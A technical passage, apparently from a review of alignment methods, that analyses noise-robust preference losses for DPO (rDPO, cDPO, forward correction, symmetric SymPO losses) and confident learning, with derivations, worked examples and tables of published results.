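The same calculation gives an average loss of L_B for an annotator who sincerely prefers B. Over all annotators, the expected loss is pL_A + (1 − p)L_B, the same as without flips. So the correction removes the effect of errors on the expected loss and preserves sincere disagreement, which filtering and relabelling don't guarantee.

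Natarajan and colleagues also allowed the two classes to have different flip rates. They proved that a classifier trained on the corrected loss approaches the performance of the best classifier in its family as the amount of data grows, though more slowly at higher flip rates. For the logistic loss, which DPO uses, the corrected loss remains convex in the classifier's output. On a synthetic dataset with 40% of the labels flipped, their methods reached over 88% accuracy.

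Patrini and colleagues extended the idea to any number of classes under the name backward correction. It multiplies the list of losses, one for each possible label, by the inverse of the noise transition matrix. With two classes and a single flip rate, this gives the weights above. Their other method, forward correction, applies the matrix to the model's predictions instead. For a preference pair, let p̂ be the probability the model assigns to the recorded label, which is σ(margin). The forward-corrected loss is then

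−log((1 − ε)p̂ + ε(1 − p̂)).

The backward correction has the stronger guarantee. Its expected loss equals the clean loss for every model, whereas the forward correction only ensures that the best model is the same. But the forward correction usually did better in Patrini and colleagues' experiments. On three image tasks where they spread 20% label noise evenly over the other classes, the backward correction did worse than no correction even though they gave it the true noise rates:

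| Task and network | No correction | Backward | Forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 14 layers | 83.7% | 81.5% | 85.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 32 layers | 86.6% | 83.0% | 87.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 44 layers | 57.9% | 55.1% | 64.0% |

Each figure comes from a single run. On a two-class film review task, the two corrections performed about equally well. Patrini and colleagues suspected that the backward correction is hurt by numerical problems in inverting the matrix or by how drastically it changes the loss.

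### The rDPO loss

DPO is already a two-class problem, since the model has to predict which response the label favours. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, therefore applied the 2013 correction to it directly:

L_rDPO = [(1 − ε) L(chosen, rejected) − ε L(rejected, chosen)] / (1 − 2ε).

Here L(chosen, rejected) is the ordinary DPO loss, −log p̂, and L(rejected, chosen) is the loss with the label reversed, −log(1 − p̂). The reversed loss is always larger than the ordinary one by exactly the margin. Substituting that in gives a simpler form:

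L_rDPO = L_DPO − [ε/(1 − 2ε)] × margin.

rDPO adds to DPO a reward proportional to the margin in favour of the dataset's label, whether or not that label is correct. At ε = 0.2, the reward is a third of the margin.

An older method, conservative DPO (cDPO), adds the loss for the reversed pair, whereas robust DPO subtracts it. Eric Mitchell proposed cDPO in 2023 as a form of label smoothing, which trains a classifier towards a softened target instead of full confidence in the recorded label. The cDPO loss is (1 − ε) L(chosen, rejected) + ε L(rejected, chosen), which simplifies to L_DPO + ε × margin, so it penalises wide margins.

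Suppose the flip rate is ε = 0.2 and the true preference probability is p = 0.95. With unlimited labels, DPO learns the observed preference probability, q = 0.77. cDPO learns 0.66, because it shrinks the preference toward 0.5 a second time. rDPO and the forward correction both recover 0.95. *To Smooth or Not?* (2021) shows more generally that when all classes have the same flip rate, backward and forward correction both amount to label smoothing with a negative rate.

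TRL, Hugging Face's open-source training library, offers rDPO as its "robust" loss. According to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* page, the user supplies a flip rate of at least 0 and less than 0.5 through the label_smoothing setting. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* also describes cDPO, which uses the same setting for its rate. A user who sets the rate but forgets to select the robust loss could therefore get cDPO, the opposite of the intended correction.

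Chowdhury and colleagues also considered the forward correction, but rejected both it and cDPO because their losses are biased. Patrini and colleagues had proved that the forward correction has the right optimum, so bias is a weak reason to reject it. The objection to cDPO is a good one because cDPO has the wrong optimum. The main experiments in *Provably Robust DPO* do not include the forward correction.

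### What happens to a suspect pair

DPO pushes the model towards each pair's recorded label with a weight of σ(−margin), which equals 1 − p̂. Chowdhury and colleagues derived the corresponding weights for cDPO and rDPO. Xu and colleagues derived the weight for forward correction as part of flipping-aware DPO, which lets the flip rate vary by pair. The table shows all four weights at a constant ε = 0.2.

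| p̂ | DPO: 1 − p̂ | cDPO: 1 − p̂ − ε | rDPO: 1 − p̂ + ε/(1 − 2ε) | Forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.28 | 0.12 |

The last row is a suspect pair, one whose label is very likely wrong according to the model. DPO gives it a weight of 0.95, and rDPO raises that to 1.28. rDPO adds the same amount to every pair's weight, so it never gives a pair less weight than DPO does. If the label is flipped, rDPO pushes the model harder in the wrong direction than DPO does.

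rDPO still works because it adds the same weight to correct labels as to flipped ones, and there are more correct labels. Take 1,000 labels on pairs with an obvious answer, 200 of them flipped, and a model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.95. Under DPO, the 800 correct labels pull towards the right answer with a total weight of 40, while the 200 flipped ones pull away with a total of 190, so the model's probability for the right answer falls. Under rDPO, the totals are about 307 and 257, which leaves a net pull of 50 towards the right answer, the same as 1,000 clean labels would produce under DPO.

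This calculation does not identify flipped labels, because the amount that rDPO adds depends only on ε and not on the particular pair. One could still rank pairs by the trained model's margins, as after ordinary DPO.

The forward correction's weight, by contrast, rises at ε = 0.2 until p̂ falls to a third, then drops towards zero as the model contradicts the label more strongly. The correction therefore gives almost no weight to the labels that look most like errors. This helps if the model is right, but if the model has learned something false, the labels that could correct it also get almost no weight. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025), which introduced an outlier-based method, proves that rDPO lacks this protection, because the influence of a flipped pair does not fade to zero even when the pair is extreme.

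### The guarantee

Chowdhury and colleagues proved a limit on how far the expected reward of an rDPO-trained model falls short of the best possible model's. With n pairs and d adjustable parameters, the shortfall is at most a constant times

√κ / (γβ(1 − 2ε)) × √(d/n).

The factor κ is small when the starting model's responses cover the range of responses a good model might give. β is the usual DPO parameter. γ is the slope of the logistic function at the largest margin the assumptions allow, and it shrinks quickly as that margin grows. At a margin of 5, γ is about 0.0066, which multiplies the limit by about 150. The formula is therefore more useful for showing how the error scales than for predicting its size.

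Flips multiply the error bound by 1/(1 − 2ε), which is 1.25 at ε = 0.1, 1.67 at ε = 0.2 and 5 at ε = 0.4. Because the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, making up for the flips takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs, or 2.8 times as many at ε = 0.2. This matches the simple calculation for close pairs given earlier. Chowdhury and colleagues compare rDPO on noisy labels with DPO on clean ones, but they do not prove how much worse DPO would do on the noisy labels.

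The proof assumes that the flip rate is known and the same for every pair, and that annotators' judgements follow the Bradley-Terry model. It also assumes that the responses come from the starting model and vary enough to reveal the effect of every parameter, and that the parameters and the features they act on are bounded. Finally, it assumes a log-linear model, which for a language model means training only the last layer on top of a frozen network. For a full neural network, Chowdhury and colleagues proved a weaker result with an extra error term that doesn't vanish as the number of pairs grows, so the strong guarantee does not cover ordinary fine-tuning. Im and Li's more recent *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2026) drops the usual assumption that training runs to convergence and analyses a finite number of steps.

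The correction also increases variance. For a given pair, the rDPO loss takes one value if the label is correct and another if it is flipped. The resulting variance is ε(1 − ε) × margin² / (1 − 2ε)², which is 0.44 times the squared margin at ε = 0.2 and 6 times at ε = 0.4. Chowdhury and colleagues report a bound that looks harmless at any flip rate because it applies to the loss before division by 1 − 2ε. The useful signal in that undivided loss shrinks by the same factor.

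### Experiments

Chowdhury and colleagues first tested the correction on film reviews. They trained GPT-2 Large, a small language model from 2019, to continue the opening words of IMDb reviews positively. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. They kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, took 10,000 of them for training, and flipped 40% of the labels at random. They also tested the correction in the older two-stage procedure, with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO as the second stage. The table shows the average reward at the end of training.

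| Procedure | Clean labels | Flipped labels, no correction | Label smoothing | rDPO correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Reward model and PPO | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The correction recovered all the performance DPO had lost to the flipped labels. Label smoothing made DPO's results worse but improved the reward model's. Chowdhury and colleagues describe the two sets of results as similar and don't mention this difference.

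These were close to ideal conditions for rDPO. The classifier determined every label, so p was 1 for every pair and there were no minority labels. The flips were random, and rDPO was given the true rate. Training ran for 1,000 steps of 16 pairs, so the model saw each pair less than twice on average and had little chance to memorise it. At ε = 0.4, rDPO also gives every pair a weight between 2 and 3, whereas DPO's weights lie between 0 and 1. This makes training close to counting votes, which works well when the majority is always right.

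In the second test, on HH, Chowdhury and colleagues tried flip rates of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and got the best accuracy on held-out labels with 0.1. They then measured how often a judge model preferred the trained model's answers to the dataset's chosen responses, and reported the improvement over the starting model.

| Model trained | Judge | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Llama-2-13b-chat | 22.20% | 18.34% | 24.32% |
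| Llama-2-7b | GPT-4 | 45.78% | 39.16% | 51.20% |

They call rDPO "significantly better" but give no margins of error. They chose the rate that worked best for rDPO and then used it for cDPO, which might have done better with a smaller one. The chosen rate also isn't an estimate of the flip rate in HH, since 0.1 was the lowest value they tried.

A more recent test gives some support to this ranking. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), rDPO with the true flip rate averaged 45.3, compared with 40.7 for DPO and 36.8 for cDPO, but it recovered only part of the performance lost to the flips.

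### A loss with no floor

Unlike the DPO loss, the rDPO loss on a pair can fall below zero, because of the term that rewards wide margins. At ε = 0.2, it is about −0.95 at a margin of 3 and about −10 at a margin of 30. A model flexible enough to fit each pair separately can lower the loss indefinitely by widening the margin in favor of every recorded label, including the flipped ones. Patrini and colleagues had already noted that the backward-corrected loss can be negative, and *SIGUA* (2018) proposed a non-negative version on the grounds that a true risk is never below zero.

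This is consistent with the proof that the expected loss is correct. If many people labelled the same pair, the opposing labels would limit the margin. The rDPO loss on that pair has a minimum as long as the more popular response gets less than a share 1 − ε of the labels, and with the right ε the expected share never exceeds 1 − ε. But with only one label per pair, the response recorded as preferred has 100% of the labels, so the loss has no minimum. In practice, the margins stay limited because a language model uses the same parameters for all pairs and training stops early. Chowdhury and colleagues' theorem avoids the problem by assuming that the parameters are bounded.

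The forward-corrected loss is bounded on both sides. At ε = 0.2 it ranges from 0.22, when the model gives the recorded label probability 1, to 1.61, when the model gives it probability 0. A model trained with this loss can still overfit. In *Label Noise*, Toner and Storkey (2023) calculated the average loss for two classes with 40% of the labels flipped and no sincere disagreement. A model that gave the correct label probability 1 on every example would have a loss of 0.673, while one that memorised every recorded label could reach 0.511. They propose reversing the direction of training whenever the loss falls below the higher figure.

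Memorisation also provides an argument for label smoothing. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) analyses networks that memorise individual examples. If an example's only label is wrong, loss correction leads the network to memorise the error, while smoothing at least keeps it from becoming fully confident. With ε = 0.2, cDPO stops pushing towards a recorded label once p̂ reaches 0.8.

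### Using the wrong flip rate

The cancellation in rDPO depends on using the right rate. Suppose the true rate is 0.2 and a developer assumes 0.3. The weights are then 1.75 and −0.75, and the expected loss for an annotator who prefers A is

(0.8 × 1.75 − 0.2 × 0.75) L_A + (0.2 × 1.75 − 0.8 × 0.75) L_B = 1.25 L_A − 0.25 L_B.

This is 1.25 times the clean loss minus 0.25 times the reversed loss, which leaves a bias that more data will not remove. The next table shows what rDPO would learn from unlimited labels when the true flip rate is 0.2.

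| Assumed rate | p = 0.6 | p = 0.75 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (same as DPO) | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| 0.2 (correct) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.88 | No finite optimum |

Assuming too low a flip rate corrects the loss only partly, which is still better than no correction. Assuming too high a rate exaggerates every preference, and in this example the loss has no lower bound for any pair with p above 0.83, even with unlimited labels. The forward correction would have the same wrong target values, but its loss would level off.

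A low guess for the flip rate is therefore safer. The rate of 0.1 that Chowdhury and colleagues used on HH may be too high for its clearest pairs. Bai and colleagues' calibration results suggested that at most about 5% of the labels on clear helpfulness pairs are flipped. If the true rate on those pairs is 5%, assuming 10% leaves the loss without a minimum wherever p is above about 0.94.

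## Errors that favour one side: symmetric losses for preference pairs

Robust DPO assumes that every label has the same chance of being flipped and that the developer knows this chance. Nishimori and colleagues try to avoid both assumptions. They argue that two error rates, one for each side of a pair, reduce to a single average rate. Their method, Symmetric Preference Optimization (SymPO), trains with a symmetric loss, whose best model doesn't depend on that rate. Their argument about the loss is sound, but their argument about the error rates needs a condition that their proof omits and their own example doesn't meet.

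### From two error rates to one

In the example, an annotator who favours GPT-4 compares its answers with those of the older GPT-3.5. Take GPT-4's answer as the first response in each pair. The annotator makes no errors when GPT-4's answer is better (ε₊ = 0), but picks the wrong answer half the time when GPT-3.5's is better (ε₋ = 0.5). If GPT-4 has the better answer in a share π = 0.8 of the pairs, the overall flip rate is

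πε₊ + (1 − π)ε₋ = 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

One could object that an annotator who likes GPT-4's answers is expressing a sincere preference, but the arithmetic is the same either way.

The proof relies on the fact that swapping the two responses in a pair reverses both the label and the sign of the margin, which leaves the loss unchanged. Randomly swapping each pair with probability one half therefore doesn't affect training. The better response then comes first half the time, and the chance of an error is 0.1 whichever position it occupies. Nishimori and colleagues conclude that the lopsided errors are equivalent to flipping every label with probability 0.1. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) had already asserted the equivalence in a single sentence. The journal version of the SymPO paper, *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and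 colleagues, 2026), repeats it in the abstract.

But 0.1 is only the average flip rate over all the pairs. The robustness result for symmetric losses requires every pair to have that rate, and shuffling the stored data doesn't change which labels are wrong. In the example, labels still have a 0.5 probability of being wrong on pairs that GPT-3.5 should win and are always correct on the others. The proof also requires both rates to be below 0.5, so it doesn't quite cover the example.

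The reduction works only if every pair has the same flip rate. For a given preferred response and a given rejected one, let s be the probability that the preferred one came first. The flip rate for that pair is sε₊ + (1 − s)ε₋. If ε₊ and ε₋ differ, this rate is the same for every pair only if s is, which means that the combinations of preferred and rejected response must have the same distribution whether the preferred response comes first or second.

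Randomising the order in which annotators see the responses achieves this when errors depend on screen position. Then s is ½ and the flip rate is (ε₊ + ε₋)/2 for every pair, even if an annotator tends to click on the left. Randomising doesn't help with the annotator who favours GPT-4's answers, because that bias is the same whichever side the answer appears on.

Suppose GPT-4 has the better answer in 600 of 1,000 pairs and GPT-3.5 in the other 400. If the labels have an error rate of 0 in the first group and 0.4 in the second, 160 labels wrongly favour GPT-4. The table compares two imperfect reward models.

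| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly | Labels matched with these errors | Labels matched with 16% flips on all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always favours GPT-4 | 600 | 760 | 568 |
| Correct on all of GPT-3.5's 400 pairs and half of GPT-4's 600 | 700 | 540 | 636 |

Uniform flips would leave the better model ahead, but errors that favour one side give the worse model a much higher score. A model that ranked all 1,000 pairs correctly would match 840 labels and score higher than either of these models, so the problem arises when a model can't rank every pair correctly.

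The reduction therefore covers annotators who favour one side of the screen, provided the order was random, but not those who favour a particular developer or long answers. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) found that when flips depended on response length, the robust method Dr.DPO performed worse than plain DPO at flip rates of 20% and above.

### A loss that does not need the flip rate

Write z for the margin. A loss ℓ is symmetric if

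ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) = K

for every z, where K is a constant. SymPO uses either the sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^z), or the ramp loss, which falls in a straight line from 1 at a margin of −1 to 0 at a margin of 1 and is flat elsewhere. In both cases K = 1. DPO's logistic loss isn't symmetric, since the same sum is 1.39 at a margin of 0 and 3.10 at a margin of 3.

With a flip rate of ε, the expected loss on a pair with clean loss ℓ(z) is

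(1 − ε)ℓ(z) + εℓ(−z) = (1 − ε)ℓ(z) + ε(K − ℓ(z)) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(z) + εK.

Under a symmetric loss, flips multiply every reward model's expected loss by the same positive factor and add the same constant. The models therefore keep their order, so the best one on clean labels is also best on noisy labels. The developer doesn't need to know the flip rate ε, only that it is below one half. Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, proved that only symmetric losses always preserve the whole order.

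A symmetric loss also gives a pair's label the same weight whether it is correct or flipped. In the earlier example of 1,000 labels on obvious pairs, 200 of them flipped, the model gave the right answer a probability of 0.95, and the flipped labels outweighed the correct ones by 190 to 40 under DPO. With the sigmoid loss, every label has a weight of 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, so the correct labels outweigh the flipped ones by 38 to 9.5. But as with the forward correction, a model that is confidently wrong about a pair learns slowly from correct labels.

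Van Rooyen and colleagues showed that, with unlimited data, a completely flexible model would learn the right classifier under the logistic loss too, so it wouldn't need a symmetric loss. But reward models are never completely flexible, because the margin of A over C must equal the margin of A over B plus that of B over C.

Random flips can make a model trained with the logistic loss rank responses in the wrong order. Suppose four responses rank A, B, C, D from best to worst, with B only slightly better than C and the other gaps very large. Annotators mostly compare A with B, A with D, and C with D. At a 10% flip rate, the labels on each of these comparisons split 90 to 10, which corresponds to a reward difference of 2.2 under the Bradley-Terry model. The fitted rewards therefore put B and D both 2.2 below A, and C 2.2 above D, so C ranks above B. If annotators rarely compare B with C, those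 few labels won't correct the mistake. A symmetric loss would recover the right order, given enough data.

### Why the right order is enough

SymPO guarantees policy improvement, meaning that the trained language model's responses have a higher average true reward than the starting model's. This guarantee only requires the learned reward to be rank-preserving, meaning that a response with a higher true reward than another must also have a higher learned reward.

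In the second stage of RLHF, the best model multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r/β), where r is the learned reward, and then rescales the results to add up to one. If r ranks the responses correctly, better responses get larger multipliers, so probability moves from worse responses to better ones. The gain in average true reward equals the covariance between the true reward and the rescaled multiplier, which is positive when the two rise together.

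For example, three equally likely responses with true rewards of 0, 1 and 4 have an average true reward of 1.67. Training on learned rewards of 0, 1 and 2 with β = 1 raises that average to 2.9, while training on the true rewards would raise it to 3.8. So learning rewards in the right order guarantees some improvement over the starting model, but it doesn't guarantee the largest possible improvement or a better result than DPO.

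The theorem also assumes that data is unlimited and that any two possible responses have some chance of being compared. Real preference datasets are far from meeting these assumptions and often have just two responses per prompt.

### What happens to close calls

Symmetric losses recover the direction of a preference but not its strength. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019) proved in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* that the best margin is M × sign(p − ½), where p is the share of annotators who prefer A and M is the margin at which the loss is lowest (infinity for the sigmoid loss). A pair on which 51% of annotators prefer A therefore has the same best margin as one on which 95% do. Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that this rules out uses that need a measure of confidence, such as letting a classifier decline doubtful cases.

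Detecting flipped labels is another such use. In the earlier table for 10% flips, 95 of the 140 labels against the majority are errors for pairs with p = 0.95, but only 60 of the 420 are for pairs with p = 0.6. If the two groups are combined, a detector with access to the true rewards would rank the 140 first, and 68% of those labels are flipped. A detector with only the direction of each preference would have to treat all 560 alike, and 28% of those are flipped. In practice, training stops early and margins should grow faster on clear pairs, so some of the difference between clear and close pairs will probably remain, but the theory doesn't guarantee it.

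Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, make a similar trade-off in a different way. Their loss, UDPO, is the forward correction applied to DPO, apart from an added constant, and needs only an upper limit on the flip rate. An upper limit is enough because they assume that p = 1 for every pair, so pushing the model to full confidence can't be a mistake. Under that assumption, the loss even handles the example with error rates of 0 and 0.4, as long as the assumed rate is at least 0.4. When people sincerely disagree about a pair, setting the rate too high exaggerates the majority's preference, as it does in rDPO.

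### Experiments

Nishimori and colleagues first used pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection. The true reward was the digit itself, and the Bradley-Terry model generated the labels, so a 5 beat a 4 only 73% of the time. They trained a small image network on 10,000 pairs for 100 passes through the data, measured how often it identified the larger digit in new pairs, and averaged the results over five runs.

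| Labels flipped | Ramp (symmetric) | Sigmoid (symmetric) | Unhinged (symmetric) | Logistic | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | 91.2% | 77.7% | 89.8% | 89.4% |
| 10% | 89.9% | 88.9% | 76.9% | 80.8% | 81.2% |
| 20% | 86.8% | 85.6% | 74.0% | 73.9% | 74.5% |
| 30% | 82.2% | 80.9% | 70.0% | 66.2% | 66.5% |
| 40% | 70.8% | 68.8% | 61.6% | 58.3% | 57.6% |

The ramp and sigmoid losses did far better than the logistic loss, but the theory probably doesn't explain most of the difference. If a model that is right 89.8% of the time has a share ε of its answers reversed, its accuracy becomes ε + (1 − 2ε) × 89.8%. The logistic results are all within about one percentage point of this formula, as one would expect if the network memorised the flipped labels during its 100 passes through the data and applied them to similar pairs. The theory concerns the expected loss and does not address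 memorisation. The ramp and sigmoid losses give little weight to strongly contradicted labels, which may explain the improvement.

The results for the unhinged loss, 1 − z, support this reading. This loss is also symmetric, but it gives every label the same weight and has no lower limit. It performed worst of the five losses when no labels were flipped, and Charoenphakdee and colleagues had also found that it did poorly with convolutional image networks.

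Nishimori and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2 3B-Instruct for one pass on 20,000 pairs from HH and, separately, from UltraFeedback. They flipped labels at random and gave rDPO and cDPO the true rate of these added flips. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether the model's responses were more helpful than reference responses. The table shows how often the model's responses won.

| Loss | HH, no added flips | HH, 20% | HH, 40% | UltraFeedback, no added flips | UltraFeedback, 20% | UltraFeedback, 40% |
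|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5% | 81.8% | 79.6% | 60.3% | 58.3% | 55.5% |
| cDPO | 84.3% | 80.8% | 79.7% | 60.2% | 56.8% | 54.4% |
| rDPO | 84.4% | 81.6% | 79.7% | 60.4% | 58.1% | 55.2% |
| ROPO loss | 86.3% | 83.6% | 81.2% | 62.9% | 62.9% | 58.4% |
| Ramp | 85.5% | 85.1% | 79.7% | 61.2% | 62.1% | 59.5% |
| Sigmoid | 85.8% | 84.4% | 82.1% | 63.3% | 63.5% | 60.7% |

At 40% flips, the sigmoid loss beat DPO by 2.5 percentage points on HH and 5.2 on UltraFeedback. About half of that lead was present without added flips. That half may reflect errors already in the datasets, or an advantage of the loss unrelated to errors. The closest competitor, the loss from Liang and colleagues, is a mixture of the logistic and sigmoid losses, with most of the weight on the sigmoid. Nishimori and colleagues generated responses ten times, with standard deviations of about one to two points, but these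 don't include differences between training runs. The journal abstract's wording, "competitive or higher performance" than existing robust methods at high noise, is a fair summary.

The added flips were random and equally likely on every pair, so the experiments test the symmetric losses but not the claim about errors that favour one side.

The near-tie between rDPO and DPO is also doubtful. On HH with 40% flips and a model of the same size, Wang, Liu and colleagues measured win rates of 84.4% for rDPO, 69.8% for DPO and 85.6% for UDPO. They tuned each method's settings and compared the responses with those of the model before preference training, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. Still, a gap of 15 points is hard to reconcile with one of 0.1. The formula for rDPO in Nishimori and colleagues' appendix may explain part of the difference. As printed, it adds the loss for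 the reversed label instead of subtracting it, which turns rDPO into a rescaled cDPO. This could be a misprint, since the printed formula for cDPO is also wrong. Without flips, that formula would train the model against every label, and the results show that this didn't happen.

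## Estimating the flip rate and flagging errors with confident learning

Robust DPO requires the flip rate, while symmetric losses avoid that requirement but lose information about how strong a preference is. Confident learning estimates the rate from the noisy labels themselves and also flags individual labels that look wrong. Northcutt and colleagues developed it for ordinary classification and released it as an open-source package, cleanlab. It suits preference data in which every pair has an obvious answer. When people sincerely disagree, it counts part of the disagreement as error, as do the other estimators that use only noisy labels.

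### How the method works

The method requires the recorded labels and, for every example, a predicted probability of each possible label, which can come from any classifier. These predictions must be out-of-sample, because a model trained on a wrong label may have memorised it. Northcutt and colleagues split the data into four parts, train on three, predict the labels of the fourth, and repeat until every example has a prediction.

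Next, the method sets a threshold for each class j:

t_j = the average of p̂(j; x) over all examples x with recorded label j.

Here p̂(j; x) is the predicted probability that example x has label j. If the model is overconfident about a class, the threshold for that class rises to match.

The method then fills in a table called the confident joint. An example with recorded label i adds one to row i, column j, if the model gives class j a probability of at least the threshold t_j. If several classes meet their thresholds, the method uses the most probable one. If none does, it leaves the example out. The diagonal counts examples whose recorded label matches the class selected this way, and the other cells count suspected errors, such as images labelled "fox" that the model confidently classifies as dogs.

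To make up for the examples it left out, the method rescales each row to sum to the number of examples with that recorded label, then divides the whole table by the size of the dataset. The result estimates the joint distribution, which is the share of the data with each combination of recorded and true label. The off-diagonal cells add up to the estimated error rate. Dividing each cell by the total for its true label gives the noise transition matrix.

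The last step is pruning. The simplest version removes every example counted in an off-diagonal cell. Other versions use the estimated joint distribution only to decide how many examples to remove, starting with those whose recorded labels are least plausible under the model.

### The theorems and their conditions

Northcutt and colleagues assume class-conditional noise and one hidden true label per example. Their Theorem 1 covers a model with "ideal" predictions, which depend only on an example's true class and equal the noise rates. If 20% of dog photographs are labeled "fox", the model must give every dog photograph, even an unusual one, a probability of 0.2 for "fox". With such predictions, if each diagonal entry of the noise transition matrix is the largest in its row and column, the method finds all the wrong labels and no others, and estimates the joint distribution correctly, apart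 from rounding. Northcutt and colleagues point out that a simpler rule, flagging every label that isn't the model's first choice, would also work here.

Theorem 2 allows each prediction its own random error, provided the error never moves the prediction across the threshold. It also requires that no example passes two thresholds and that each diagonal entry is the largest in its row. Under these conditions, the method again finds all the wrong labels and no others. This result follows mostly from the condition on the errors, because thresholding must sort the labels correctly if every prediction is already on the correct side.

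In experiments that are now several years old, Northcutt and colleagues switched 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The confident joint flagged 84% to 91% of the wrong labels, depending on how unevenly the errors fell across the classes, and a little over three quarters of its flags were correct. Removing the flagged examples raised test accuracy from about 60% to about 87%. The researchers also checked 500 flagged images from ImageNet, a much larger collection, by hand. They found some problem with 58% of them, but these included images that showed several objects or whose classes had overlapping definitions.

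A test on Amazon reviews excluded two-star and four-star reviews because they are easy to confuse with one-star and five-star ones. Keeping them could have inflated the error counts and made the method look more effective than it is. Pairs that are hard to judge raise the same problem in preference data, and a dataset with one label per pair doesn't show which pairs these are.

### Two examples with preference pairs

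Preference datasets often store the chosen response first, which would put every label in the same class. Confident learning therefore requires shuffling the two responses in each pair and recording which one the annotator chose. The classes "first response better" and "second response better" are then symmetric, so both thresholds equal t, the average probability that the model gives to the recorded label. The method flags a pair when the model gives the opposite label a probability of at least t, that is, when the margin is at or below −log(t/(1 − t)).

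Confident learning therefore ranks suspect pairs by margin, as Wang and colleagues did with their ensemble of reward models. Unlike their method, it uses held-out predictions and has a rule for where to cut off the ranking.

Suppose first that every pair has an obvious answer (p = 1), that errors flip 20% of the labels, and that the model has learned the observed preference probabilities exactly. The model then gives the better response a probability of 0.8. The recorded label favors that response 80% of the time, so the threshold is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The opposite label has a probability of 0.8 on flipped pairs and 0.2 on the rest, so the method flags exactly the flipped 20% and estimates the flip rate correctly. Predictions on individual pairs could be off by up to 0.12 in either direction without changing this result, provided the errors average out.

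Now suppose there are no flips, but half the pairs have p = 0.9 and half have p = 0.6. The average probability of the recorded label is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 on the clear pairs and 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 on the close ones, so the threshold is 0.67. No close pair reaches it, so the method leaves them all out. On the clear pairs it flags the 10% of labels that go against the majority, which is 5% of the whole dataset. Rescaling then applies the 10% rate to the close pairs too, so the estimated error rate is 10% even though the true flip rate is zero. The estimate also doesn't match the share of minority labels, which is 25%.

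The next table adds a version of this example in which errors flip 10% of the labels. Counts are for 1,000 pairs.

| | No flips | 10% flips |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Flagged labels | 50 | 90 |
| Flipped labels among them | 0 | 45 |
| Estimated error rate | 10% | 18% |
| Labels against the majority | 25% | 30% |

When 10% of labels are flipped, half of the flagged labels are flips, and the method misses 55 of the 100 flips. Fifty of the missed flips are on close pairs, and the other five are on clear pairs where the flip produced the majority's answer. Pruning by the estimated error rate would remove 180 labels, about 58 of them flips and the rest sincere.

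Pruning also distorts the remaining preferences. In the example without flips, removing the 50 flagged labels turns a 90–10 preference on the clear pairs into a unanimous one.

### Which condition fails

The ideal condition fails in the second example because p varies from pair to pair, but the exact reason depends on what counts as the true label. If the true label is the answer most annotators would give, the recorded label is wrong for 10% of clear pairs and 40% of close ones. The noise then depends on a pair's content, so it isn't class-conditional.

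If we instead treat each annotator's own judgement as the true label, random flips are class-conditional. But to make ideal predictions, the model would have to work out from the text alone whether the annotator belonged to the 60% or the 40%, and more training data won't make that possible. Theorem 2 doesn't cover a model that gives 0.9 to the response a minority annotator rejected.

When all pairs in a dataset are equally hard, confident learning can mistake minority labels for flips even if the ideal condition holds, because those labels look like flips occurring at a constant rate. In the earlier example, where p = 0.75 on every pair and there are no mistakes, the threshold is 0.625 and the method flags every minority label.

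For a model that has learned the observed probabilities exactly, the threshold t is the average of q² + (1 − q)², which is also the rate at which two annotators would agree on the same pairs. The method goes wrong because t, like any agreement rate, can't separate flips from sincere disagreement.

The right cutoff depends only on the flip rate ε. For the best possible detector, it was p = 1 − ε, which corresponds to an observed preference of (1 − ε)² + ε². If every pair has an obvious answer, t equals this value, so confident learning uses the right cutoff. Hard pairs lower t without changing the right cutoff. In the example with 10% flips, the right cutoff is 0.82, but confident learning uses 0.61. InstructGPT's labelers agreed 72.6% of the time, which would put t at about 0.73. If their flip rate was 5%, the right cutoff would be about 0.91.

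A small change in how contentious the pairs are can also nearly double the estimate. In the example without flips, changing the close pairs from p = 0.69 to p = 0.71 moves them over the threshold and raises the estimated error rate from 10% to 19.5%.

Finding the errors exactly, as guaranteed by the theorems, is very demanding with preference data. Under the Bradley-Terry model, n pairs with a large margin m produce about n × e^(−m) minority labels. To expect at most one minority label among 160,000 pairs, roughly the size of HH, the margins would have to be about 12, whereas p = 0.95 corresponds to a margin of 2.9. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* finds that this log n scale limits what any method can recover from one annotation per pair.

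### Other estimators of a constant flip rate

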